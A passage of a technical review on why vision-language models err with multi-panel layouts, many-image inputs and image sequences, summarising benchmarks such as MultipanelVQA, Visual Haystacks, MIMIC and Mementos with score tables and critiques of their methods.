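Fan and colleagues built MultipanelVQA, a benchmark of 6,600 questions, three for each image. Of these, 300 are about 100 real images, half of them posters and half web screenshots. The other 6,300 are about synthetic images, which a program made by placing two to eight pictures on a blank canvas, either in a grid or scattered. The program used every set of pictures in every layout, so if models score higher on one layout than another, easier pictures can't be the reason.

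The three questions test different things:

- A presence question asks whether any or all of the pictures contain something.
- A content question gives a position and asks about the picture there.
- A location question describes a picture and asks which of four positions it is in.

Before building the synthetic images, Fan and colleagues showed each picture alone to the models they planned to test and kept only those about which the models answered a question correctly. The content question repeats that question and adds a position, so a wrong answer must be at least partly due to the layout. The control is weaker for the presence and location questions because the models had not answered them before. The researchers describe no such filter for the real posters and screenshots.

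The first four columns of scores are for synthetic images.

| | Presence | Content | Location | Average | Average, real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.8% | 97.1% | 94.0% | 96.0% | 99.0% |
| GPT-4o | 94.3% | 83.0% | 49.0% | 75.5% | 78.2% |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 81.0% | 72.5% | 63.2% | 72.2% | 72.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 81.0% | 61.2% | 56.2% | 66.1% | 73.7% |
| GPT-4V | 84.8% | 62.5% | 38.4% | 61.9% | 66.0% |
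| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 76.9% | 58.7% | 36.6% | 57.4% | 60.1% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 56.6% | 55.7% | 47.6% | 53.3% | 44.1% |
| InstructBLIP | 56.8% | 46.3% | 50.3% | 51.1% | 39.6% |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 71.8% | 47.9% | 20.9% | 46.9% | 43.9% |
| Random guessing | 47.2% | 43.5% | 24.4% | 38.4% | 37.7% |

The content scores are the most informative because the models should have scored 100% on the same pictures shown alone. The layout therefore lowered GPT-4o's score by about 17 points and LLaVA-1.5's by about 41, which left LLaVA-1.5 only 15 points above guessing.

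GPT-4o nearly matched people when asked whether something was in the image, but got only 49.0% of the questions right when asked where it was. If the pictures had been too small to recognise, its score on the presence questions should have been lower too. Some of the gap may come from clumsy wording such as "between the top left and bottom left", but people coped with it.

### Which features of a layout matter?

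Fan and colleagues then changed the synthetic images in several ways. The table shows how many points each model's average score rose or fell.

| Model | Less similar neighbours | Grid, not scattered | Larger pictures | Plain background, not chequered | Answers written in captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro Vision | +7.1 | +3.2 | +0.2 | +1.8 | +0.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | +4.5 | +4.0 | −0.5 | +4.9 | −9.8 |
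| GPT-4o | +3.5 | +2.7 | −1.6 | +5.8 | −0.2 |
| GPT-4V | +2.5 | +4.8 | +2.0 | +5.8 | +6.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | +2.3 | +3.5 | +1.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | −1.7 | +0.6 | +0.3 | −1.7 | +0.4 |
| InstructBLIP | −1.2 | +6.9 | −1.0 | −2.8 | +2.7 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | −3.0 | −3.3 | +0.1 | +1.0 | +2.4 |

Differences of a point or two mean little here, because LLaVA-1.5's average on synthetic images is 57.4% in the main results but 52.9% as the baseline for most of these comparisons. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

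The five models with the best average scores all did better when the neighbouring pictures looked less like the target. The other three did slightly worse, but their scores were fairly close to chance. This is evidence of interference, although the test may exaggerate it because the replacement neighbours came from DALL-E 3, an image generator, while the target stayed the same. A real photograph may be easy to pick out among generated pictures.

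Fan and colleagues also conclude that larger pictures generally help, but their results don't support this, because the average change across the eight models was only 0.1 points. A shortage of pixels could still make pictures harder to read, since the program enlarged them by trimming empty margins and may not have made them much bigger. Picture size may also explain part of the advantage of grids, because some grid layouts include double-size pictures.

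The caption result is the strangest. Each caption contained the question and the correct answer for its picture, so a model that could find and read the right caption should have done extremely well on content questions. GPT-4V gained 6.9 points, but GPT-4o and Gemini gained almost nothing and LLaVA-NeXT lost 9.8. The captions may have been too small for some models to read, or the models may have read them but couldn't tell which one belonged to the position in the question.

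Accuracy also fell for every model as the number of pictures rose. More pictures mean more possible interference and more positions to tell apart, so this trend doesn't favour either explanation.

### Do numbered panels help?

If models have trouble with descriptions of position, numbering the pictures might help. Fan and colleagues added a caption such as "Figure 0" to each picture and asked the content questions again. Then they also put the picture's number in the question, next to the description of its position.

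| Model | No numbers | Numbers in image | Numbers in image and question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.6% | 73.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 80.0% | 75.2% | 83.3% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 67.9% | 57.9% | 60.5% |
| GPT-4V | 62.2% | 61.4% | 64.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 57.6% | 57.4% | 56.4% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 55.2% | 58.1% | 57.6% |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 49.8% | 47.4% | 47.6% |
| InstructBLIP | 45.2% | 45.7% | 45.4% |

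Numbers that the question didn't mention made several models worse, perhaps because they added clutter. Mentioning them helped Gemini, GPT-4V and MiniGPT-v2 by at most 3.3 points, and InstructBLIP by only 0.2 points. If the models could read the numbers, clumsy descriptions of position are therefore unlikely to be the main problem.

### Small pictures or distracting neighbours?

Fan and colleagues also separated the effect of picture size from the effect of the neighbouring pictures. They first removed the neighbours, leaving the target at its original size and position on a blank canvas, and every model improved. They then showed the target alone at full size, with many more pixels, and every model answered correctly. For most models, removing the neighbours helped more than enlarging the target.

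So pixels matter, but for most of these models the neighbouring pictures matter more. Fan and colleagues attribute this to interference. But with only one picture on the canvas, a model can ignore the words "top left" and still answer correctly, so the experiment can't distinguish interference from a failure to bind content to position.

A better test would keep the neighbours and mark the target clearly, for example with a bright red border. If accuracy recovered, the models had mainly been failing to locate the target. If it stayed low, the neighbours were probably interfering even after the models had located the target. The numbered captions come close to this test, but a small number is much easier to miss than a border.

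### Why features end up on the wrong object

Matching pictures to positions is one case of a more general problem called binding. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) defines binding as telling which features belong to which objects in a scene. A model shown a red square and a blue circle may detect "red", "blue", "square" and "circle" correctly and still report a blue square.

*Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (2024) traces such errors to the way models reuse representations. If a model had a separate code for every combination of features, such as red squares and blue squares, it would never confuse the two, but it would need 100 codes for ten colours and ten shapes. With one code for each colour and each shape, it needs only 20, and whatever it learns about red triangles also helps it with other red objects. However, two objects in the same scene may then share codes,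 which makes them easier to mix up.

In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) found signs of this reuse in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The model's vectors for single coloured letters had a correlation of 0.93 with the pattern expected from shared codes and 0.63 with the pattern expected from separate codes. When the model searched for a target, such as a green T, among other letters, its attention went mainly to letters that shared the target's colour or shape. This fits the MultipanelVQA result that similar neighbours are more harmful, but the evidence is indirect.

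Position seems to play a part in binding too. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025) reports that multimodal models keep track of objects with a kind of spatial index that doesn't depend on what the objects are, and traces binding errors to failures of this index. Interference and binding failure may therefore be two parts of the same process, in which similar objects interfere and the model then attaches a feature to the wrong place.

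People can avoid these mix-ups by looking at one object at a time. Haputhanthri and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to do something similar, writing down each object's coordinates, colour and shape before answering. They trained another version to answer directly. Both learned to find a single target among 50 letters almost perfectly, but only the version that listed the objects stayed accurate when the test scenes contained more targets. More targets should have made the task easier, so the direct version had probably learned a shortcut.

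The same happened with counting. After training on at most ten objects, the pointing version counted 11 to 15 objects well, while the direct version's accuracy fell to 0% for larger counts. Haputhanthri and colleagues conclude that pointing eliminates binding errors, but their evidence comes mostly from letters and simple shapes on plain backgrounds. With real photographs, both versions struggled even with counts they had trained on.

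### Reading every card and still choosing wrongly

A model can also read everything in a layout correctly and still give the wrong answer. Dai, Wang and Xie (2026) tested this in *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* with grids of two to eight cards. Each card describes an item by its cost, weight, value, colour, type and list of compatible items. The model usually has to choose three items that stay within a cost and a weight budget, include a required colour, respect a limit on one type and are all compatible. Each grid has exactly one valid combination.

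Qwen2.5-VL-3B read every field of every card correctly in 90.5% of the eight-card grids, but chose the valid combination in only 5.75%. Misreading doesn't explain the difference, because the model chose correctly in only 5.8% of the 362 grids it had read perfectly. However, the reading questions were separate from the choice, so the model may have read the cards less accurately when it had to choose.

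Other models had more trouble with the grid itself. LLaVA-OneVision read every card perfectly when it saw them one at a time, but read all eight correctly in only 2% of the grids. Gemma-3-4B read all eight correctly in 35.5%. Both made most of their mistakes on the lists of compatible items. A grid adds neighbouring cards and may also leave fewer pixels for each card, so these results don't show which caused the errors.

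Adding cards also makes the puzzle itself harder. A model shown two cards has to choose both, while a model shown eight has 56 ways to choose three. The table shows how often models chose the valid combination when they saw the grid and when they received the same facts as text.

| Cards | Possible choices | Random guessing | Qwen2.5-VL-3B: image / text | Qwen2.5-VL-32B: image / text | Gemma-3-27B: image / text |
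|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 99.8% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| 4 | 4 | 25% | 53.0% / 67.8% | 90.5% / 86.5% | 70.5% / 85.3% |
| 6 | 20 | 5% | 18.0% / 29.5% | 39.3% / 49.3% | 33.8% / 48.0% |
| 8 | 56 | 1.8% | 5.8% / 15.5% | 18.5% / 28.3% | 19.8% / 33.5% |

The larger models did better, and text usually helped. But even Gemma-3-27B failed on two-thirds of the eight-card puzzles with text alone, so vision can't be the whole cause.

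Finding the cards wasn't the main difficulty either. When the question described the three target cards and asked only for their names, Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 97.5% of the eight-card grids right, compared with 12.3% when it had to work out the combination. Gemma-3-4B got only 65.8% right on the naming task, so trouble finding the cards did cause some of its errors.

Dai and colleagues also applied one kind of rule at a time. With only the colour and type rules, four models chose correctly in 90% to 96% of the eight-card grids. Guessing would score about 65%, though, because about 36 of the 56 combinations satisfy those rules. With only the compatibility rule, the models scored between 12% and 48%, while guessing would score about 6%. The models seem to have had difficulty checking relations between cards.

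The same thing happened in a path-finding task. Each card gave one link in a network, with its start, end and cost, and the model had to find the lowest-cost route from A to H. Four models read every card correctly in isolation, but their accuracy at finding the route fell from at least 94% with four cards to between 13% and 43% with sixteen, although the correct route always had three links. The puzzles also contained an accidental hint, since the correct links were always numbered 01 to 03 and had lower costs than all the others. Dai and colleagues report a similar gap in a stricter version without these cues.

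Much of the failure on the card task probably comes from the prompt, which told the models to return only the chosen items, so they couldn't add up costs or compare lists in writing. When Qwen3-VL-8B could reason through the candidates first, its success on 195 eight-card grids rose from 5.6% to 48.2%.

Only 104 of the 195 step-by-step responses contained a final answer that the scoring program could read, and 94 of those were valid. Most of the remaining 51.8% failed because the final answer was missing or badly formatted, and there is no way to know how many of them followed correct reasoning. The 51.8% therefore seems to be weak evidence for Dai and colleagues' claim that a large gap survives step-by-step reasoning.

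Dai and colleagues got still better results when the models copied the cards into a structured list and a conventional program searched it for a valid combination. With Qwen2.5-VL-3B's copies of the eight-card grids, the program succeeded 92.3% of the time, compared with 5.3% when the model chose from its own copy. The method depends on complete copies, though, and Gemma-3-4B usually left out some cards, so the program succeeded only 0.5% of the time with that model's copies.

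### Newer models and scientific figures

Scientific papers often combine photographs, charts and diagrams in one figure, and answering a question about a figure may require several of them. *CrossPanel* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 2,650 four-option questions about such figures. In one question, the model must identify a treatment group from its six-month results, then find that group's result on a different measure at twelve months.

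Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did best, with 73.4%, followed by Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with 68.4% and GPT-5.4 mini with 67.6%. GPT-4o, the best model on MultipanelVQA, scored 45.0%. The main results don't show how much of the difficulty comes from the layout, because they include neither human scores nor scores for each panel shown alone. These are smaller commercial models, so the leading ones might do better.

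Models sometimes chose the correct answer without reading the figure properly. Lu and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to judge the models' explanations for 251 questions. Depending on the model, between 8.4% and 56.6% of correct answers had explanations with at least one factual error about the figure. Every model's most common error was misreading the evidence at the place it had chosen. Models also often chose the wrong object, and less often matched an object to the wrong part of another panel.

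They also tested two kinds of help on 57 questions. One was a hint that named the object and conditions to look for, but not the value to read. The other was a set of enlarged sections of the figure, given as extra images. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B found the right value in 29 cases without help, 42 with the hint, 30 with the extra images and 39 with both. The hint helped this model a lot, while the extra visual detail barely helped. However, the hint also removed some of the reasoning, because working out which object to look for was often part of the question.

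The smaller Qwen3.5-4B needed both the hint and the extra images. Its number of correct values rose from 25 to 32 with the hint and to 36 with both. In one example, it read the wrong treatment group when given only the extra images. With only the hint, it found the right group but misread a value of about 0.5 as zero. With both, it got the group and the value right. At least for a small model, finding the right part of a figure and having enough detail to read it are separate problems.

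Models also struggle with relations within a single diagram. *SciFigBench* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 4,352 figures that explain the methods of research papers, and found that even strong models were weak at understanding how the parts of a figure relate.

For the benchmark described in *A Pathway to General-Purpose Scientific AI* (2026), people recorded the letter and coordinates of every panel, so a model can receive the relevant region directly instead of searching for it. Users can do something similar by cropping the image to the panel they want to ask about. Cropping works less well when the answer depends on several panels, and sending them all as separate images creates other problems.

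## Why does accuracy fall as images are added?

Suppose someone uploads 35 holiday photographs, only two of which contain dogs, and asks how many dogs there are in total. To answer correctly, a model has to find those two photographs, ignore the 33 irrelevant ones (called distractors) and add up the dogs. If the total is wrong, the answer alone doesn't show which step failed.

The photographs also make the input very long. LLaVA-OneVision, an open model from 2024, uses about 730 visual tokens per image, so 35 images fill 25,550 places in the sequence. The question might add 15 words. The language model's attention weights across the whole sequence always add up to one. If every token of the relevant image scores s points higher than every token of the others, and all N images have the same number of tokens, the relevant image's share of the attention is

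eˢ / (eˢ + N − 1).

Suppose an attention layer scores the relevant image higher than each of the other n − 1 images by s. After softmax, the relevant image receives e^s / (e^s + n − 1) of the attention. With s = 3, that share is 95% for two images and 37% for 35. Real models have many layers and can learn to raise s, so the formula doesn't predict accuracy. But distractors could weaken the evidence in this way even when the model ranks the right image first.

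### Finding one image among many

Early tests on long image sequences mostly measured whether models could read text. One demonstration of Gemini 1.5 used a long video with a secret word written across a single frame, and the model had to report the word. Models did almost perfectly on tests like this, which made long sequences look easy to handle.

*Visual Haystacks* (Wu, Biamby and colleagues, 2024) used ordinary photographs instead. A typical question is "For the image with a truck, is there a dog?" Only one photograph contains a truck, but some of the others contain dogs, so noticing a dog somewhere isn't enough. Guessing would score 50%.

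Given only the truck photograph, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the open model InternVL2 did about as well as a specialised object detector. Adding distractor images lowered the accuracy of all the multimodal models, by about 40% in the worst cases. The single-photograph test is a matched control, so an inability to recognise trucks and dogs can't explain the drop.

Wu and colleagues also had a multimodal model caption each photograph and gave only the captions to a language model. The multimodal model wrote the captions without seeing the question, so they could easily leave out an object needed to answer it. Even so, with 20 photographs this method matched or beat the open multimodal models. This suggests that irrelevant captions do less harm than irrelevant images, although the method may also have benefited from a shorter input.

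### Does the position of the image matter?

For the models of 2024, accuracy depended on where the relevant photograph appeared in the sequence, and a worse position lowered it by up to 25%. GPT-4o did worst when the photograph was in the middle, while Gemini 1.5 Pro did best when it was near the beginning. With five images or fewer, three open models did best when it came last, closest to the question.

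These position tests used only 100 questions, so small differences mean little. The largest drop probably also overstates the typical effect, because it was the most extreme of many comparisons. Still, different models did best with images in different positions, so it's unlikely that one feature of their common design explains all the patterns. Differences in training are a plausible cause, but the experiment didn't test this.

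### Combining evidence from several images

Wu and colleagues also asked models whether all, or any, of the photographs with a truck contained a dog. In one version they removed the distractors, leaving only relevant photographs. Accuracy still dropped sharply when the number of photographs rose from one to two, then fell more slowly or levelled off at three.

GPT-4o did best in this version, but with distractors it did much worse than Gemini 1.5 Pro. Gemini's accuracy stayed above 65% and fell only about 5 points between 5 and 100 images. Combining relevant images and ignoring irrelevant ones are therefore at least partly separate skills.

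*More Images, More Problems?* (Das, Bulat and colleagues, 2026) studied the combination of the two more closely. Its benchmark, MIMIC, has 13,800 questions about photographs from COCO, a widely used labelled collection. The counting task controls how many images contain the object and how many are distractors. An answer is correct only if the total is exactly right. The table shows LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy.

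| Images containing the object | Few distractors | Many distractors |
|---|---|---|
| One | 79.0% | 66.5% |
| Two | 75.0% | 12.5% |

With one relevant image, "few" means one distractor and "many" means 34. The sequences have at most 35 images, so with two relevant images "many" presumably means 33. All four scores are multiples of half a percentage point, so there were probably about 200 questions per condition. With that many questions, the fall from 75.0% to 12.5% is far too large to be chance.

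If the model handles one relevant image correctly 66.5% of the time, it should get two right about 0.665² = 44% of the time. This assumes that each of the two images is as easy as the single one, that errors on them are unrelated, that any error makes the total wrong, and that the model adds the counts correctly. In practice, an overcount and an undercount can cancel out, which would push the score above 44%. The actual score was 12.5%, much lower than two separate chances to fail would suggest.

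With few distractors, the same calculation predicts 62%, but the model scored 75.0%. Combining two images therefore became especially hard for the model only when there were many distractors.

Totals may also be larger when two images contain the object, which makes an exact count harder. Another version of the task avoids this by using seven images and a fixed total number of objects, but accuracy still fell as the objects were spread over more of the images. When four of the seven images each contained one object, LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy was only 9%. Counting a single object in a photograph is easy, so the difficulty must lie mainly in finding the right images and adding the counts. Asking about several kinds of object at once also lowered accuracy sharply.

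The main experiments used LLaVA-OneVision, Qwen2-VL and InternVL2, all from 2024. Das and colleagues found the same pattern in the newer Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL-8B, which did well when one image contained the object and worse when several did. Newer training has not removed the problem from these open models. The published graph doesn't give exact scores.

### Too many images or too many tokens?

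Adding images also adds tokens, so either could be causing the errors. To separate them, Das and colleagues kept the number of images at ten, three of which contained the object, and shortened the sequence by averaging neighbouring visual tokens. All the models counted better when the sequence was four to eight times shorter.

Averaging improved accuracy even though it discards detail. To test whether the loss of detail was itself the reason, the researchers shrank the photographs and enlarged them again before encoding. This blurred the images without changing the number of tokens, and it didn't produce the same improvement. They concluded that sequence length was the main problem, more than the number of images.

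LLaVA-OneVision normally uses about 7,300 tokens for ten images, but it counted best when the ten images took roughly 900 to 1,800, about as many as it normally uses for one or two. Das and colleagues therefore say that such models still behave largely like single-image models.

The attention formula above can't explain the improvement, because averaging reduces the number of vectors per image by the same factor for relevant and irrelevant images. A more plausible explanation is that the models had learned mainly from shorter sequences. The blurring control is also imperfect, because blurring and averaging don't lose the same information. Blurring removes detail before the encoder processes the image, while averaging combines vectors that the encoder computed from a sharp image.

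Another experiment joined the separate images into one large grid while keeping the number of tokens about the same. The table gives average scores for six models, calculated from the published results. The listing score is F1 and the others are accuracy.

| Task | Separate images | One grid |
|---|---|---|
| Count objects | 29.4% | 33.0% |
| Name the object found in every image | 46.0% | 44.9% |
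| Name the object found in only a minority | 26.7% | 35.2% |
| List all objects in a category | 44.0% | 45.9% |

Three of the averages changed little, which fits the idea that length matters more than the number of separate images. The 8.5-point gain on the minority-object task fits it less well. Individual models also varied a lot. Qwen2-VL-2B's counting accuracy rose from 21.8% to 38.8%, while the 7-billion-parameter version lost 9.6 points at naming the shared object. (The grid was still harder than a single picture, so this doesn't contradict the finding that panel layouts cause errors.)

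Accuracy at naming the shared object also stayed about the same as more images were added. That task has no distractors, and each extra image helps rule out wrong answers, which may have made up for the added length. Its sequences had at most eight images, so the result is weak evidence about inputs with 35.

In *OMIBench*, Chen, Luan and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with more than 1,300 science and mathematics olympiad problems, which average about three images each. Joining each problem's images into one raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 24.05% to 33.71%. They concluded that having to relate separate images was the main source of difficulty.

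The size of this gain is doubtful. If the four subjects are weighted to reproduce the other models' overall scores, GPT-4o's subject scores imply an overall accuracy of about 29%, so the true gain may be less than five points. The experiment also tested only GPT-4o, so it is weak evidence against the length explanation.

### Do images leak into one another?

A model may also attribute the contents of one image to another. *Mitigating Cross-Image Information Leakage in Multi-Image Understanding with Large Vision-Language Models* (Park, Lee et al., 2025) calls this cross-image information leakage. In one example, a model correctly chose the caption "yellow tulips" for a picture shown alone, but chose "yellow tulips and red roses" for the same picture when a picture of red roses was added. When the added picture showed different flowers, the wrong answer included those flowers instead.

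One test used 500 pairs of images. Each image had a correct caption, a caption for the other image and a caption that merged the two. Qwen2.5-VL-3B usually favoured the correct caption when shown one image, but when it was shown two, the probabilities of all three captions centred near chance, about a third. The effect also appeared in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, to varying degrees.

The wrong choices alone don't prove that visual information from the two images has mixed. A model might also choose the merged caption if it processed each image correctly but failed to identify which one the question was about, since that caption best describes the whole input.

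Park and colleagues found more direct evidence inside the model. They averaged each image's vectors after the last layer of the language model and found that the averages for different images were more similar when the images were processed together than when they were processed separately. This is consistent with the model mixing information between images, but some of the similarity could come from the shared context without causing errors.

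In a language model, each token can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones, so the second image's tokens can take in information from the first image. The answer's tokens come after both images and can draw on either. If mixing between visual tokens causes leakage, accuracy should fall more on questions about the second image than on questions about the first.

Das and colleagues measured attention between visual tokens in LLaVA-OneVision, using 50 samples with four images each. Tokens attended heavily to other images in the early layers, but mostly to their own image from about the middle of the network onward. The pattern was the same with six images.

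The researchers suggest that this shift may help explain why the model has trouble combining images, but their measurement shows only that both occur in the same model. The shift could even be useful, if the early layers compare the images and the later ones work out the details of each. When the researchers blocked attention between images in the later layers during fine-tuning, the model did better on their benchmark, so it is hard to attribute the errors to too little attention between images in those layers.

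### Can the model look at one image at a time?

Processing each image separately would prevent leakage, but the model could no longer compare the images. Park and colleagues tested this by having models respond to each image alone and then answer from those responses, with the order of the images stated. On MIRB, a benchmark of questions about several images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 50.5% to 38.2%, evidently because the written responses left out information the model needed.

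Their own method, FOCUS, keeps all the images in place but adds strong noise to every image except one. It repeats this for each image and combines the results:

ℓ = Σᵢ (ℓᵢ − αℓ_noise).

Here ℓᵢ is the model's scores for each possible next word when only image i is clean, and ℓ_noise is the scores when every image is noisy. Subtracting α times ℓ_noise reduces the influence of answers that the noise itself produces.

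FOCUS worked best on small sets of similar images. On Winoground, which uses pairs of captions with the same words in a different order, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score for matching captions to images rose from 39.75% to 58.50%. On Mantis-Eval, a broader test, Qwen3-VL-8B improved from 65.4% to 68.7%. Gains on MuirBench, another multi-image benchmark, averaged only 0.4 points for the larger models.

Park and colleagues measured 28.7% accuracy for the unmodified LLaVA-OneVision 7B on MuirBench and 29.8% with FOCUS, but Das and colleagues report 41.7% for the unmodified model. Differences in prompts or settings may therefore affect accuracy far more than FOCUS does.

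FOCUS also has to run the model once for each image and once more with noise added to all of them. It had mixed results on long inputs when the task depended on finding one relevant image, which suggests that leakage and retrieval are different problems. A method designed to reduce position effects didn't reliably improve MIRB scores either, so position bias may be a third problem that needs its own remedy.

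### Do models use the images in their examples?

People sometimes give a model a few solved examples before the real question, such as three photographs with good captions before a fourth photograph to describe. *What do vision-language models see in the context?* (dos Santos, Colombini and Avila, 2025) replaced the example photographs with black rectangles and kept the captions, to test whether seven models from 2023 and 2024 used the photographs.

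This barely changed the quality of most models' new captions, and the two InstructBLIP models even improved on two of the three datasets. The models seem to have relied mainly on the example captions. Because the example photographs were chosen for their similarity to the new one, a model could describe the new one well by copying parts of their captions, without using the example photographs.

This doesn't show that the models couldn't see the earlier images. The task was to describe the last photograph, which didn't require using the others. A question that required comparing it with an earlier photograph would be a stronger test.

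When dos Santos and colleagues removed the example images and left only the captions, the LLaVA models and one InstructBLIP model did better. Unlike blacking out the images, this shortened the sequence, so the result fits the token-averaging experiment. Removing the images can also make the format unfamiliar, which is probably why a version of Idefics2 trained on mixed sequences of images and text did much worse with captions alone.

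LLaVA-1.5's score fell to zero with eight or more examples. Dos Santos and colleagues attribute this to its training on single image-text pairs, but there may be a simpler cause. Eight examples and the new photograph take 9 × 576 = 5,184 visual tokens, and LLaVA-1.5's language model was built for sequences of at most 4,096 tokens.

On OMIBench, too, Chen and colleagues found that solved example problems helped more when their images were removed, although the model still received every image for the problem it had to solve. The text solutions may have been easier to learn from than extra diagrams.

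### Are problems with more images just harder?

On OMIBench, average accuracy fell from about 40% for problems with one image to below 15% for those with six or more. But an olympiad problem with six diagrams may also need more steps or more specialised knowledge, and the analysis doesn't control for difficulty. It is also unclear where the one-image problems came from, since OMIBench reports that every problem has at least two images.

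The extra images contain useful evidence. When Chen and colleagues gave models only the first image, accuracy fell by at least 10 points. So leaving images out isn't a general solution, even if distractors make the useful images harder to use.

The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 50.53% when another model judged the answers and 42.79% under stricter matching. On a sample of 52 problems, it scored 48.1%. Two people with advanced science or engineering training scored 80.8% and 82.7%, and two undergraduates scored 57.7% and 61.5%. People can solve many of the problems the model missed, but we can't tell from these scores how much of the model's difficulty came from reading several images and how much came from the science.

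The breakdown of errors isn't much help because it differs between the paper's two versions. In one, 13% of errors are attributed to misreading an image and 41% to faulty logic, while in the other the figures are 35% and 25%. Both versions attribute about 30% to relating information between images, so if that figure is right, most of the errors had other causes.

### What happens with newer models and longer documents?

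Results for more recent commercial models suggest that a longer input isn't always worse. *SIN-Bench* (2026) tests models on the text and figures of scientific papers, some of which are tens of thousands of tokens long. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar average scores, but as the inputs grew, Gemini's scores followed a fairly consistent trend while GPT-5's split into a high group and a low group.

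The researchers suggest that the longer inputs mainly contained more figures, some of which supported the answer or repeated useful information, while others made the right evidence harder to identify. Average accuracy across all the papers could therefore stay almost unchanged even if the added figures helped on some questions and caused errors on others. The explanation remains a hypothesis, because the longer papers could differ from the shorter ones in other ways. Adding known distractors to the same paper would test it directly.

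## Why do models misreport events in image sequences?

Suppose three photographs show a robot arm beside a drawer that is closed, then half open, then fully open. The arm is opening the drawer. In reverse order, the same photographs show it closing the drawer. A model that recognises the arm and the drawer in every photograph still can't tell opening from closing unless it uses the order.

To describe the event, the model has to work out that all three pictures show the same drawer, put the drawer's states in order and infer what happened in between. The model is prone to guess at the last step, because there may be no picture of the arm touching the drawer. Reporting an action or event that the sequence doesn't show is a behavioural hallucination, while reporting an object that isn't there is an object hallucination.

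### How Mementos scores a description

*Mementos* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) contains 4,761 image sequences: 3,505 of everyday life, 1,101 of robots and 155 from wordless comics. Each everyday sequence consists of a video's first frame and every 100th frame after it, which leaves gaps of more than three seconds at 30 frames per second. In the comics, an artist chose the key moments.

The model writes one paragraph about what happens. GPT-4 then lists the objects and behaviours (verbs or verb phrases) in that paragraph and in a reference description that people wrote or corrected. A synonym table is used to standardise the wording, so that "lift up" becomes "pick up", for example, and a program compares the lists. Each cell below gives the F1 score for objects, then for behaviours.

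| Model and input | Everyday life | Robots | Comics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V, separate images | 53.5% / 33.6% | 63.0% / 34.0% | 41.7% / 18.1% |
| GPT-4V, one combined image | 38.0% / 24.0% | 28.6% / 23.6% | 25.9% / 12.9% |
| Gemini, separate images | 37.1% / 21.6% | 43.2% / 39.4% | 38.5% / 16.3% |
| Chat-UniVi, separate images | 39.1% / 24.9% | 32.4% / 21.1% | 28.1% / 12.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5, one combined image | 40.2% / 26.7% | 39.3% / 18.0% | 31.0% / 10.3% |
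| InstructBLIP, one combined image | 34.3% / 24.6% | 17.3% / 22.7% | 25.1% / 9.0% |

Models usually had more trouble with behaviours than with objects, especially in comics, though InstructBLIP was an exception on robots. The comics scores probably come from only 50 sequences, the number in the validation set.

Wang and colleagues suggest that open models did badly on robots and comics because their training data contained little like them. But most of the open models received all the frames joined into one image. Joining the frames cut GPT-4V's object score on robots from 63.0% to 28.6%, below LLaVA-1.5's, so this format may explain part of the open models' poor results.

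### What the automatic scoring can get wrong

The reference descriptions cover only the main objects and what they do, so any extra detail counts as a mistake, even if it is true. On robot sequences, GPT-4V's behaviour recall was 60.7% but its precision was 24.4%, meaning it mentioned most of the reference actions along with many that were not in the reference. Many robot sequences contain only one to three actions, so a wordy description could get low precision even if everything in it were true.

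The synonym table may also favour some models. It covers words that GPT-4V, LLaVA and Gemini used, so another model could lose points for a correct but different verb. GPT-4V also drafted the reference descriptions for everyday life, which people then corrected, so its answers may resemble them in wording. Verbs probably vary more than nouns. One person might write "climbs" and another "ascends" for the same action, and this could account for some of the gap between objects and behaviours.

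To check GPT-4's keyword extraction, people extracted the keywords by hand for 200 sequences. Most scores changed by only 1 to 4 points, and GPT-4V's behaviour F1 fell from 34.1% to 32.7%, so GPT-4 extracts keywords well enough. However, both methods used the same reference descriptions, so the check can't reveal true actions that the references left out. The paper also doesn't report how well a second person's description would score, which would be a useful baseline.

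### Three proposed causes

The first proposed cause is that models infer wrong actions from objects they have misidentified. In one example, a model mistook the setting for a tennis court and then described someone holding a racket and playing tennis. To test this, Wang and colleagues measured the correlation between the F1 scores for objects and behaviours. For GPT-4V with separate images, it was 0.13 in everyday life, 0.01 for robots and 0.16 for comics. A correlation of 0.13 accounts for less than 2% of the variation. Even a stronger correlation wouldn't prove that object errors cause behaviour errors, since a blurry or crowded sequence makes both more likely.

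Models may also assume that common actions occur together. When a robot arm opened a drawer by gripping its side, GPT-4V reported that the arm appeared to grasp the handle, as is usual. This assumption resembles the language prior that leads models to miscount animals' legs. *Mementos* supports this explanation with individual cases only.

The third proposal is that early errors compound, which Wang and colleagues call a snowball effect. In one sequence, a robot arm seemed to approach a cube in the first picture but moved towards a disc from the second picture on. The model based the rest of its description on the first picture. In another sequence, a model described the arm as cooking and never mentioned that it moved a pot from one stove to another.

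A snowball effect, in which one error leads to others, is plausible because a model generates each word partly from the words it has already produced, but the statistical evidence for it is weak. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4V and LLaVA-1.5 had lower recall when a sequence contained more events. Recall is the share of events that a description mentions, and the prompt asked for a single paragraph. A paragraph that correctly mentions five events has a recall of 100% if there were five and 33% if there were fifteen, even if no error led to another. A fall in precision, the share of described events that actually occurred, would have been better evidence.

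### Blurring the first images

You, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Behavioral Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Models for Sequential Images*, tried to test the last two causes more directly. For common associations, they measured how often two behaviours appear in the same captions:

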